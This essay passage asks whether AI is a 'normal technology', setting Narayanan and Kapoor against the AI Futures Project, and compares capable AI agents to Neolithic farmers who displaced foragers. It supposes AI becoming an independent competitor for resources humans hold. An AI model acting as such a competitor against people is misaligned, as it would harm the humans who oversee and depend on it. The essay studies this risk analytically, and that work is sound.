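A more basic objection is that AI systems, unlike wheat and ploughs, may be able to make plans. Dafoe distinguishes tools, such as an abacus, from agents, which pursue goals and can act without a user directing each step. If AI systems become capable agents, the history of technology may be the wrong place to look for precedents. Manheim also raises this possibility and asks whether AI might be more like the appearance of a new and cleverer species.

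Researchers disagree about whether AI is a normal technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overcome the limits that make AI look normal today.

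If AI becomes an independent competitor, the relevant comparison for humans is with the foragers who met Neolithic farmers, not with the farmers. What happened to those foragers depended less on whether farming was pleasant than on whether the farmers wanted their land, and whether the foragers could join the farmers or keep them out. On Gotland, foragers lived alongside farmers for centuries, while in much of Europe they contributed only a small share of later ancestry.

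The comparison between AI systems and arriving farmers also has limits. Farmers and foragers had the same basic needs and could have children together, so a forager could become a farmer's relative. AI systems need electricity and places to put computers, not farmland for food. People are also still choosing what to train AI systems to do and how much control to give them, whereas foragers did not design the farmers who arrived.
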